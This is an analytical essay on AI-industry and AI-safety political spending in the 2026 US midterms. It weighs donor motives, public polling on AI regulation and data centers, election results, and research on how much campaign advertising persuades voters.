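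Anthropic does no better by this test. Campaign Legal Center reported in September 2026 that investors valued OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. Anthropic's $40 million to Public First Action is about 0.004% of that, the equivalent of $2 from someone with $50,000. A company can't spend its valuation, but the donation was clearly no great sacrifice. It is harder to say whether it was an investment. Stronger rules would cost Anthropic money directly, which is some evidence that it gave out of conviction, but they might also cost its competitors more and make customers trust Anthropic.

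Leading the Future takes the less charitable view, with its co-leader Josh Vlasto telling Fortune (2026) that Anthropic, its investors and the groups it funds would spend millions to send Bores to Congress. The charge is fair to raise, but Vlasto was speaking for a network whose own donors have at least as much money at stake in the rules.

Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher, gave $500,000 to Public First's super PACs. His gift is more likely to show how much he cares than a gift from someone who runs an AI company, but we would need to know his wealth to judge how much of a sacrifice it was. Many of the network's other donors work at Anthropic, and their wealth may depend on the company they are helping to regulate.

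The public can't judge how much a donor sacrificed without knowing who the donor is, so donations from unnamed donors can't show the public how much those donors care. This applies to both camps' nonprofits. In April 2026 Public First Action had more than $50 million in cash, according to Axios, and at least $30 million of it must have come from donors it has not named.

### Donors who believe in their cause

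Donors in both camps can reply that they are trying to help the country. A person could want Congress to take the lead on AI rules without owning shares in an AI company. Someone who already thinks AI will do enormous good is also more likely to invest in it or start a company, so a donor's potential profit from a policy doesn't show that profit is why she supports it. Wilson himself thought that ideas, alongside material interests, have an important influence on regulation.

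A donor's sincerity is a good reply to the accusation of greed, but it doesn't make donations a good measure of how much people care, because a sincere billionaire can still give 40,000 times as much as an equally sincere person with $50,000. The billionaire's sincerity also doesn't increase the number of people who agree with her.

It is hard to tell from donors' actions whether they are motivated by belief or self-interest. Sledge counted $50.7 million from the two main networks in the primaries, followed by a sharp drop in spending on congressional races as public anger about AI grew. An investor would cut back if ads had stopped working, but so would a sincere donor. Actions against a donor's own interest are more informative. Brockman's decision not to make his second gift may also be informative, since trouble among his own staff may matter more than money to someone that rich.

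### Small donations, volunteering and protest

One person can give a candidate's campaign at most $7,000 for a primary and general election together, so a campaign would need at least 3,572 donors to raise $25 million. This limit makes direct contributions a much better guide than super PAC money to how many people care.

Bores had raised $2.2 million by the beginning of 2026, which would take at least 315 individual donors. Most of them lived far from the district he hoped to represent. City & State's *Only 12% of Alex Bores' donations come from NY-12* (2026) found that almost half of the money came from California, and that Berkeley, a city of about 122,000 people, gave more than all of Manhattan. His rival Micah Lasher raised 68% of his money in Manhattan. Bores' donors cared about AI policy, or at least about his campaign, but their donations were poor evidence of how Manhattan felt.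 His campaign replied that he was raising money from ordinary Americans wherever he could because the industry was spending $10 million against him.

Employees of AI companies gave to Bores too. Before the primary, Transformer counted these contributions:

| Employer | Contributions | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 56 | $186,000 | $3,321 |
| Google | 30 | $73,800 | $2,460 |
| OpenAI | 21 | $57,500 | $2,738 |
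| Microsoft | 8 | $23,000 | $2,875 |
| Meta | 7 | $16,250 | $2,321 |

These aren't small donations, and the 122 contributions came from at most 122 people. But the 66 from outside Anthropic deserve some weight, because those donors were helping a candidate whose rules could cost their employers money. They include 21 from employees of OpenAI, whose president was paying to defeat him.

Leading the Future's super PAC shows very little sign of broad support. Its first-quarter filing with the FEC (2026) lists receipts of $25,225,222.23, of which $25 million came from Andreessen and Horowitz. The remaining $225,000 or so includes any interest on its bank balance. This doesn't prove that few people agree with the network, because by Olson's reasoning, people who agree with it have no need to give when billionaires are already paying. Small donors are also hard to count precisely for either camp,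 because federal committees can report gifts from people who give $200 or less as a single total.

A $25 donation is weak evidence that the donor cares intensely, since a mild supporter can easily afford it. Ten thousand such donations are good evidence that many people care at least a little. Volunteering, such as knocking on doors, is better evidence of intensity because a billionaire has no more hours in a day than anyone else, though a retired person can still spare an afternoon more easily than a parent with two jobs.

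Another advantage of protest is that anyone can count the crowd. In research that Hill cites, the political scientist LaGina Gause treats the sacrifice involved in protesting as a signal of how much an issue matters to people. She argues that legislators should be especially attentive when poor people protest, because poor people give up more to be there. With donations, by contrast, a poor person's sacrifice is the easiest to overlook.

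Organized money can weaken these signals too. Citation Needed reports that Build American AI runs "grassroots" organizing, and Public First Action's ads in New Jersey asked people to call their congressman about AI safeguards. A call still takes the caller's time, but a legislator who receives a thousand calls can't easily tell how many people would have called without the ads. Goidel and colleagues also asked whether an action can take such a toll that it hurts its own cause, as a violent protest might.

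People with less income and education participate less in most kinds of political activity, including those that cost no money. To learn how much they care about AI, a legislator would therefore have to ask them directly.

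## Which side does the public agree with, and how much does it care?

Polls can test whether most citizens rank AI low, as the intensity objection assumes. They can also show whether either camp wants what the majority wants. This matters because the minority in Dahl's problem and Hill's model wants the opposite of what the majority wants.

### Do people want stronger rules?

In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters conducted between February 27 and March 3, 2026, 57% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the reverse (The Washington Times, 2026). *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that more than 75% expressed fears and concerns about AI's growth in a CNN poll that September. Neither result shows what people want the government to do, since someone can think a technology is risky and still not want a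 new law.

The often-quoted finding that 80% of Americans favor AI rules comes from a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with America's technological rivalry with China. Asked to choose between two priorities, 80% of people said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, 9% preferred the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Rules were the choice of 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans.

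The result is stronger because the question mentioned a downside. But "maintain" suggests that the rules already exist, and people who worry about data security may be thinking of their bank accounts rather than frontier models. The survey also didn't cover which rules people had in mind.

A different trade-off produced a much closer result. In March 2026 Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters which was the bigger risk: letting companies develop AI with limited regulation, or imposing strict regulations that might let a country like China take the lead. 43% said limited regulation was the bigger risk, 33% said strict regulation was, and 23% weren't sure. The words "strict" and "China" probably both affected the answers, but we can't tell how much by comparing two surveys of different people in different years.

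Support for regulation is high again when poll questions don't mention a trade-off. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that 68% of 1,320 adult citizens surveyed in June and July said the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% said it had done too much. Even among Republicans, 58% said too little. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of registered voters in a May Fox News poll called it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation.

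In all of these polls, more people leaned toward regulation than away from it, so the safeguards camp is on the majority's side on that general question. The light-regulation camp also says it supports some guardrails, so its stated position doesn't oppose the majority on whether there should be any rules. But few Americans think the country has too many AI rules.

The public's reasons are less close to those of safety advocates. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October poll with The Washington Post and Ipsos that asked about several possible harms. These are the shares who saw a "high risk" of each:

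| Possible harm from AI | High risk |
|---|---|
| Hacking of secure computer systems | 73% |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Extinction came last, but a third of the country still saw a high risk of it. The more worried advocates' proposals also have some public support. In an October 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), nearly three-quarters of adults favored slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. The institute campaigns for such measures, so its survey deserves some caution. However, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), from the Democratic-aligned polling firm Blue Rose Research, similarly found that 57% thought AI was advancing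 too fast and only 2% too slowly.

Blue Rose's results also show that people hold some of these opinions loosely. Pessimists outnumbered optimists by 39% to 18% when Blue Rose asked about AI's long-term impact on society, but optimists were slightly ahead, 44% to 41%, when it asked about AI's "future development".

### State laws or one national standard?

The camps' main dispute is over preemption, and poll answers on it depend heavily on the question. Two polls from November 2025 seem to contradict each other. In the Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025), 57% opposed and 19% supported efforts in Congress to block state AI regulation through the annual defense bill. In a survey of 1,978 registered voters by the industry association TechNet (2025), 69% called a single national standard important so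 that AI start-ups could compete against bigger companies.

Each question included a reason to give the answer its sponsor wanted. Many people might dislike adding an unrelated measure to a defense bill, whatever the measure did. TechNet's question presented the national standard as help for small companies, and a person could agree with it without realizing that state laws might disappear.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked a more neutral question in February and March, when it surveyed 1,330 adults on whether the federal government or state governments should take the lead on regulating AI. The federal government was the choice of 52%, while 15% chose the states and 33% weren't sure. Republicans were no more likely than Democrats to choose the states.

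These results are compatible. A person can want Washington to take the lead and still not want Congress to cancel state laws before it has written anything to replace them. The ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025 would have done that, and Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that voters in both parties opposed it. Federal leadership on those terms is close to what Brad Carson of Public First Action says he would accept, and it leaves room for the national framework that Leading the Future says it wants.

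But none of these poll questions described the FRONTIER Act's trade of state powers for federal rules. A third of the public has no view even on which level of government should lead, and probably far more have no view on whether states should be allowed to set stricter rules than a federal law. Both camps can cite a real poll, 52% to 15% for federal leadership or 57% to 19% against blocking the states, but neither result is a mandate for a particular bill.

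### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

In early 2026 Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance, though it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. Another of its slide decks, *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), ranked AI 30th of 40 in March and called the ranking a "maxdiff experiment", in which people see short lists of issues and pick the most and least important from each. Because people can't call everything important, the ranking is more useful than separate ratings.

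*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, dismissed the firm's AI survey as a Democratic messaging document. This is a fair warning about the survey's questions on jobs and corporate profits, since the slides end by showing which AI messages win votes for Democrats. It is a weaker criticism of AI's low ranking, because a firm promoting AI as a campaign theme had little reason to place it so low.

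Three other sources report how much AI mattered later in the year. Boudreau (2026) wrote *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* for the progressive polling group Navigator Research. The libertarian magazine Reason published *It was a data center election after all* (2026). In *Data Center Doldrums*, Lundry (2026) tracked polls and local votes on data centers.

| Poll | What it measured | Result | Reported by |
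|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator, September 2026 | Policy priorities for the president and Congress | 16% named AI, up from 7% in December | Boudreau |
| NBC News, October 2026 | Most important issue facing the country | 3% named AI data centers | Reason |
| TrueDot, late October 2026 | Most important issue in people's vote | 3% named data centers, 14th of 15 issues | Lundry |
| NBC News exit poll, November 2026 | Role of AI and data centers in the vote for Congress | 23% crucial, 33% a major factor | Lundry |
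| AP Voter Poll, November 2026 | Role of AI data centers in the vote | About 25% crucial | Lundry |

The 3% and the 56% come from different questions. A voter can name only one top issue but can call many issues major factors. In the same NBC exit poll, 90% called government corruption a major factor, 89% the cost of living and 74% the war in Iran.

TrueDot tested how much question wording matters by randomly splitting 1,952 registered voters into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, with a follow-up question only for those who said yes, and 33% of that half reported any influence. OpenAI paid for the survey and would presumably have welcomed a low number, but because the groups were random, the 24-point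 gap is good evidence that direct questions exaggerate an issue's importance.

Reason answers that even 3% is a big change, since practically nobody would have named data centers in 2024. AI is also rising quickly as a priority in Navigator's polling, but 60% of respondents named inflation and the cost of living, almost four times as many as named AI. In Hill's model, a majority that votes on other issues leaves room for an intense minority, and most voters still vote on issues other than AI.

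### The votes on data centers

On November 3, 2026, towns and counties in ten states voted directly on data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services. The side that wanted to restrict them won 40 of 41 measures, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Reason counted 39 of 41, and Lundry's fuller tracker counted 46 of 47, with a typical margin of about 77% to 23%.

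In Wilmington, Ohio, residents gathered signatures against four rezonings that the city council had approved for data centers. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% of voters still voted to overturn all four. By then they had little reason to fear that project, so many were probably objecting to how the council had made the decision.

The 47 measures drew only about 260,000 votes in total, and they weren't in typical places, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where people are already angry. But national polls suggest that the anger is widespread. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of voters nationally opposed having a data center built in their community. Lundry puts the figure at 76% overall and 62% among Republicans. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026)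 found in May that seven in ten Americans opposed one locally, and that 48% of all Americans were strongly opposed. Strong opposition is more than a mild preference, but it doesn't necessarily mean that people will vote on the issue.

Support for restrictions varied widely with the type of measure. The restrictive side averaged 81% in advisory votes on whether people wanted data centers at all and 79% in votes on specific projects. It averaged only 51% on five measures that set general procedures without mentioning data centers. Its only defeat was on one of those five, in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of 430 voters rejected a requirement for an independent review and a public hearing before the town approved large industrial projects.

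The RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act mostly set procedures for companies, so they look more like the Harwood measure than a ban on data centers. If five small local votes are any guide, the 68% who say the government has done too little may not all support specific procedures when they read them.

### Is anger about data centers really anger about AI?

Judging by the reasons people give, opposition to data centers is mostly not about AI itself. In TrueDot's survey, 23% named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centers, while 15% named harms from AI. Navigator found that the most common concerns were energy use and utility costs, at 44%, and water, at 38%, while 24% objected to secrecy and residents' lack of a say. *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from the Salata Institute, a climate research center at Harvard, puts less emphasis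 on bills. It found that whether people expected their community to become a better or worse place to live mattered more than any other single factor. People may find it easier to name a power bill than a general sense that their town is changing for the worse.

Annenberg's surveys provide the best evidence that attitudes toward local data centers are separate from attitudes toward AI. Between the spring and summer surveys, opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61%, while views of AI's effect on the country and support for regulation hardly changed. Among heavy AI users, 29% expected AI to harm the country, compared with 54% of people who never used it. But the two groups opposed a local data center at almost the same rate, 60% and 64%.

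The separation isn't complete. Navigator found that favorable opinion of AI itself fell from 49% to 42% between December and September, while unfavorable opinion rose from 41% to 51%. Some of that change may have come before Annenberg's first survey. Environmental worries also connect the two subjects. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) found that the share of Americans very or extremely concerned about that impact rose from 41% to 53% in a year, although Democrats accounted for much of the rise. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) found that many people were still unsure about data centers or unfamiliar with them.

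### Several publics

A broad and fairly steady majority wants more AI regulation, but most of its members rank the issue well below prices and jobs. This majority agrees with the safeguards camp about the general direction of policy, and it would probably object if Congress removed state protections and offered nothing in return. The public has no settled majority view on the exact terms of preemption, so neither camp can claim to represent one.

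The recent surge in activism has come from opponents of data centers. They overlap with the first group, but their complaints are about utility bills, water, land and who gets to decide. Safety advocates can't fairly count them all as supporters of rules for frontier models, and some of them use AI every day and like it.

A smaller group feels strongly about AI itself, and its views are mostly negative. In the ABC poll, 17% of Americans called AI "extremely" bad for society and only 2% called it extremely good. The critics may not agree on a remedy, because someone who fears losing her job could want quite different laws from someone who fears extinction. They also have no obvious party to vote for, since Boudreau found that many Americans trust neither party to handle AI. A candidate who promises cheaper electricity and no new data centers can appeal to many of these voters without taking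 a position on the RAISE Act.

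## Did the money change who was elected in 2026?

The money probably had little effect on who won in November, though it may have decided some primaries. AI super PACs spent about $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Molly White's campaign finance tracker, as cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Most of the money went to primaries and safe seats. Few close November races drew AI money, and the large national swing to the Democrats explains their results better than the money does.

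### Spending by each camp

Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, used Transformer's tracker instead of White's and gave a total of $72.3 million as of November 6. The light-regulation camp accounted for $27.9 million and groups that want stronger rules for $44.4 million.

The two trackers differ most on Leading the Future. Citation Needed puts the network's spending at $37.6 million, almost $10 million more than Gage gives for the entire camp. About $2 million of the gap is in South Carolina, where Transformer recorded $3.2 million for Darline Graham and Citation Needed recorded $5.2 million. The safeguards camp spent more on either count. Subtracting Leading the Future's $37.6 million from White's $79 million leaves roughly $41 million, most of which presumably came from groups that want stronger rules. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) gives a higher figure for safety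 advocates, $48 million by mid-October, but it includes donations from individual AI researchers.

In July, Axios described the safety groups as far behind the industry in fundraising. Leading the Future, an industry super PAC, had more money but left much of it unspent. By October 26 it had spent only $7.4 million on general election races. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) put the final figure at about $10 million, mostly for safe seats.

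Very little of either camp's money went to close November races, only 5% by Sledge's count in late October. So if AI money changed who sits in Congress, it probably did so months earlier, by affecting who was nominated.

### The Manhattan primary

The largest AI fight of the year was the June 23 Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent about $8 million trying to defeat Alex Bores, and groups that want stronger AI rules spent about twice that to help him. News reports gave very different totals for the race, mainly because they counted different groups:

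| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $21.3 million | The Leading the Future and Public First networks | Sledge |
| More than $23 million | Groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic | WYSU |
| $27 million | AI super PACs, with $19 million for Bores and $8 million against | Rogelberg |
| More than $29 million | All AI and tech groups | WYSU |
| More than $40 million | All outside money in the race | Sataua |

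Most of the disagreement is about the spending in favor of Bores. Sataua reports that Public First spent about $15 million. Chris Larsen's super PAC, You Can Push Back, spent another $3.3 million, which brings the total close to Rogelberg's figure of $19 million. Sledge's count implies that Public First spent only about $13 million. By any of these figures, Bores' supporters spent at least 1.5 times as much as the network attacking him.

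Bores still lost. Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, won with 39% of the vote. Bores came second, and Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, was a distant third. No AI group spent heavily to elect Lasher, but former mayor Michael Bloomberg, Lasher's former boss, gave $10 million to support him. A gift that large must have gone to an outside group.

Leading the Future could count Bores' defeat as a success, but it gained little on policy. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act too, and he supports a moratorium on building data centers. Rogelberg reported that Lasher told the "two big AI companies" in his victory speech that he wouldn't take his cues from either, then promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores.

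Public First had the opposite result. The winner agreed with most of what it wanted but owed it nothing. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that the network had wanted to be able to say it elected a "vocal AI regulation champion". It couldn't say that, even though it had spent more than anyone else in the race.

### Did the attacks help Bores?

Some safety advocates think Leading the Future's attacks made Bores a serious candidate. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, said that Bores had been polling in the single digits before the network got involved, and that the backlash had brought him "within a few thousand votes" of winning. Calvin made the claim in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, which did not cite a poll. He also noted that Leading the Future had said nothing to celebrate Bores' loss, and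 took this as a sign that the network knew it wasn't responsible.

Bores' rise is plausible, but the backlash is only one possible cause. He entered the race in October 2025, and Leading the Future named him as its target the next month. A state legislator running for Congress will often poll in the single digits eight months before a primary because few voters have heard of him. After that, his supporters spent as much as $19 million on him, and he raised millions for his own campaign. That money could have increased his support even if no voters had objected to the attacks. WYSU made the broader claim that the ads, mailers and texts from both sides had mainly raised Bores' profile.

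The network's silence is weak evidence too, since the network may have stayed quiet because it thought its ads hadn't worked or because boasting would have annoyed the new nominee. When Axios asked about the result, co-leader Josh Vlasto said only that the organization would keep supporting candidates who want a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails".

A single race can't settle the question because we can see only how it ended. If Leading the Future's ads lost Bores four points and Public First's ads won him four, he would have finished where he would have if neither network had spent anything. The result would also be the same if the attacks had gained him two points through backlash and Bloomberg's money had lost him two. The vote count can't distinguish between these possibilities, though each has different lessons for someone deciding whether to fund a super PAC.

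Lasher was already the favorite, according to Rogelberg, so the money isn't needed to explain his victory. His race was also the only one in which the two camps had fought each other at the time. In other races, many of the candidates they supported were incumbents, who usually win.

The races that a network won are just as hard to judge. The Texas Tribune (2026) wrote that American Mission's advertising helped Chris Gober win the Republican nomination. That may well be right, since American Mission paid for nearly half the ads supporting him, but we don't know how he would have done without them.

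### The November results

Leading the Future's biggest general election campaign was in South Carolina, where it supported Darline Graham, the incumbent Republican senator. By Sataua's count, two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million on her, some of it in her primary runoff. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, ran ads calling her "Data Center Darline". Andrews won 51.1% to 46.7%.

These were the main results in competitive races where either network spent money, combining the figures of Sataua and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*:

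| Race | Network and its spending | Result for the network's side |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost by 4.4 points |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Lost by about 5.8 points |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) | Lost by about 3.3 points |
| Florida 25th | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | Won by 5.1 points |
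| Florida 25th | Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Lost by 5.1 points |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Won by 6.6 points |
| Colorado 8th | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Won |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Lost |

The margins in Montana and North Carolina are from the counts at the time the losing candidates conceded.

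Leading the Future lost the Graham, Flint and Buckhout races, but its side won the Moskowitz race, which Sataua lists among the most competitive. Gage leaves out that win in writing that Leading the Future lost every competitive general election race it entered. The Moskowitz race was also the only close House race in November where the networks supported opposing candidates, and Leading the Future spent less than a third as much on it as Public First.

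The groups also spent several of these sums on primaries, which makes it harder to treat the November results as a test of the money's effect. White reports that Leading the Future's money for Buckhout and Public First's money for Marques and Ricketts went into their primaries. All three won those primaries, so the money may have helped Buckhout and Marques get that far even though they lost in November. In Nebraska, the crypto network Fairshake spent $13.5 million against Ricketts' opponent in the general election, about fifty times what Public First had spent in the primary.

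Public First did better with Democrats than with Republicans. Besides Manny Rutinel, who unseated Evans in Colorado, Gage lists three winning Democrats it supported: Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, in California. Apart from Ricketts, the Republicans on her list lost: Singer, Marques, and Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas.

Adding Leading the Future's four candidates makes thirteen. Guessing that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for all but Ricketts. Guessing that Public First's candidates would win and Leading the Future's would lose would have been right for only eight. Thirteen races are too few for a statistical test, and the networks didn't choose them at random, but among these candidates, party predicted the result much better than AI donors' support did.

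### The groups with perfect records

Two smaller groups spent against candidates who all lost. Tomorrow Together, led by veterans of Democratic politics, opposed six, and the Guardrails Alliance opposed five in the general election. Gage describes their combined record as 11 for 11.

The number counts Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, twice because both groups opposed him, so there were ten losers rather than eleven. Nine of them were Republicans running in an excellent year for Democrats, and Gage herself says this makes it hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the swing to the Democrats. The exception was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. The swing doesn't obviously explain his defeat, so it is better evidence that the Guardrails Alliance's money made a difference than any of the group's other wins, though it is only one race.

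The wider pattern of attacks had the same bias. By late October, groups skeptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats, according to Rouhandeh. Any set of attacks on Republicans in 2026 was likely to look effective.

The Alliance for a Better Future had the worst record. It spent about $1 million for Mike Rogers in Michigan, $810,000 for Susan Collins in Maine, $171,000 for Ashley Hinson in Iowa and about $81,000 for Roger Marshall in Kansas, all Republican Senate candidates who lost. The group calls for tougher AI rules, but Gage lists it as an ally of Leading the Future, and one of its ads in Kansas promoted AI while warning that left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit".

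### How the national swing confuses the verdict

Democrats won both chambers. The morning after the election, Franzen (2026) reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, citing the Associated Press, that Republicans had lost at least seven Senate seats, including one in Kansas, which had last elected a Democratic senator in 1932. Gage later counted more than 40 House seats that Democrats had flipped.

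Few observers think AI caused the swing. Zimmermann (2026), in *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections*, attributed it to voters' rejection of President Trump's agenda, the Iran war and rising costs. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote that AI "does not seem to have decided people's votes" except in certain local races and ballot measures. Hashim edits a publication that takes AI risk seriously and would have had good reason to report it if AI had decided votes more widely. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, called AI's effect on the congressional results unclear.

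Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the morning after the election were AI boosters, based on the magazine's scoring of every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). To tell whether voters punished them for supporting AI, we would need to know how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were boosters too. Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers in Newsweek's scores and Democrats averaged 1.97, so when many Republicans lose, many supporters of data centers will lose too.

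Democratic campaigns evidently thought the issue helped them. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor with ads about AI or holding tech companies to account. From 2020 to 2024, it counted only two ads that mentioned Big Tech. One of the 2026 ads attacked Buckhout in North Carolina for accepting an AI super PAC's support. The group argues that so many campaigns would not have paid for these ads unless testing had shown that they worked. The count is good evidence that campaign professionals expected the ads to help, but it doesn't show that the ads changed who won. Campaigns test whether a message sways people in a survey, and a candidate can use the most effective message in a race she would have won anyway.

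Ohio suggests how much the national mood can matter, because the crypto industry tried to defeat the same Democrat there twice. After Sherrod Brown lost in 2024, Fairshake declared that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate." In 2026 Brown ran for Ohio's other Senate seat, and he won even though the industry spent $64 million to stop him. He faced different opponents, so the comparison isn't clean. But if $40 million had been enough to defeat him in 2024, $64 million should have had a good chance of doing it again. It is more likely that he lost in 2024 because it was a good year for Trump and won in 2026 because it was a bad one.

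### Why Fairshake's 91% means little

After the 2026 elections a Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counted slightly differently and separated the close races from the easy ones. Her tracker calls a race competitive if election forecasters rate it as a toss-up or as only leaning toward one candidate, as White, in *Election results*, explains. Fairshake's record looks like this:

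| Type of race | Races | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake's candidate favored | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| All | 92 | 84 | 91% |

Fairshake's 91% win rate depends almost entirely on how many favorites it chose to support. If it had lost all 18 competitive races, it could still have reported winning 74 of 92, or 80%. If it had picked candidates by coin toss in those 18, it would have won nine of them on average, for a total of 83 (90%), one fewer than it actually won.

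The 56% win rate doesn't prove that the money was useless, either. Fairshake may have backed candidates who were slightly behind and helped some of them win, or backed candidates who were slightly ahead and made no difference. We can't judge the money's effect from a win rate alone, because we would also need to know how these candidates would have done without it.

The record looks much worse when measured in dollars. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to the losing side, most of it in Ohio. Fairshake's side won one of four competitive general elections. Crypto groups did better in competitive primaries, where $30.8 million of their $48.5 million supported the winning side.

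The same distinction applies to claims about the AI networks. White reported the day after the election that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then, with $74.7 million spent on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones. Most of the losing money was spent in Ohio, and none of that came from an AI network. Leading the Future also backed dozens of candidates in safe seats, so its leaders could cite a high win rate, but it would be as weak as Fairshake's as evidence that the money changed who was elected.

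### Research on campaign advertising

Political scientists have better ways to measure persuasion than counting winners. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments, nine of them their own, in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). In a typical experiment, a campaign mails, calls or visits a randomly chosen group of voters and leaves a similar group alone. Researchers then compare which candidates the two groups support. Because the contacted voters were chosen at random, the campaign probably caused any difference between the groups.

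Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of campaigns' average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Campaigns could sometimes move people months ahead of time, but the effect faded before they voted. Most voters in November can go by the candidates' parties. Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to guide them. Few of the experiments tested television ads, which is the main limitation in using them to judge super PACs.

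*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), by John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw, covers elections from 2000 to 2018. Stations broadcast to whole media markets, so residents of similar neighboring counties in different markets can see different numbers of ads for the same candidates. The paper compares such counties, and also examines how a county's vote changed when the balance of ads changed between elections. It finds that airing more ads than an opponent won votes in contests from president down to state treasurer, and that the effect was much larger for lower offices than for president. The effect came mainly from changing people's minds, and less from getting supporters to turn out.

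Even where television ads work, their effects are small for well-known candidates. Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti (2018) also compared neighboring counties, in the presidential elections of 2004 to 2012. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in a party's advertising advantage, roughly its typical variation from place to place, improved the party's margin by about half a percentage point. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Vavreck (2020) showed 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign to 34,000 people in 59 experiments. On average, an ad changed voting intentions by less than one percentage point.

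Later work on online ads reached similar conclusions. Minali Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) evaluated an $8.9 million social media campaign against Trump in 2020 among two million voters in five closely contested states. After eight months of ads, turnout was about 0.4 percentage points higher among people leaning toward Biden and 0.3 points lower among people leaning toward Trump, with no overall change. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) removed political ads from the feeds of a random subset of about 63,000 Facebook and Instagram users for six weeks before the same election. They detected no effect on turnout or on how much people liked the candidates.

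These were presidential campaigns, and voters already knew a great deal about Trump. An experiment by Alan Gerber and colleagues (2011) may be a better guide to a congressional primary. They persuaded the campaign of Texas governor Rick Perry to let them randomize when and where about $2 million of its television and radio ads ran in early 2006. Support for Perry rose by several points where the television ads were running, then fell back within about a week. If that is typical, a super PAC has to keep advertising until election day, and ads that ran months earlier may win no votes.

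### What the research implies for AI money

In South Carolina, Graham's supporters would have had to switch about 2.2% of all votes from Andrews to her to change the result. That is a lot to expect from $4.8 million in a general election, especially as Andrews was advertising too. The research gives little reason to think the money nearly saved Graham. It gives equally little reason to credit the $612,000 the Guardrails Alliance spent against Buckhout for her three-point defeat, since most voters in North Carolina would have voted by party whatever advertising they saw.

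The money plausibly decided some small, close primaries, though we can't say which ones. If 60,000 people vote in a primary and the winner leads by 3,000, the race would have been tied had 1,500 voters, or 2.5%, switched from the winner to the runner-up. In a race that small, a few hundred thousand dollars can buy a large share of the advertising. This gave the networks a good reason to concentrate on primaries, apart from their wish to avoid public anger in November.

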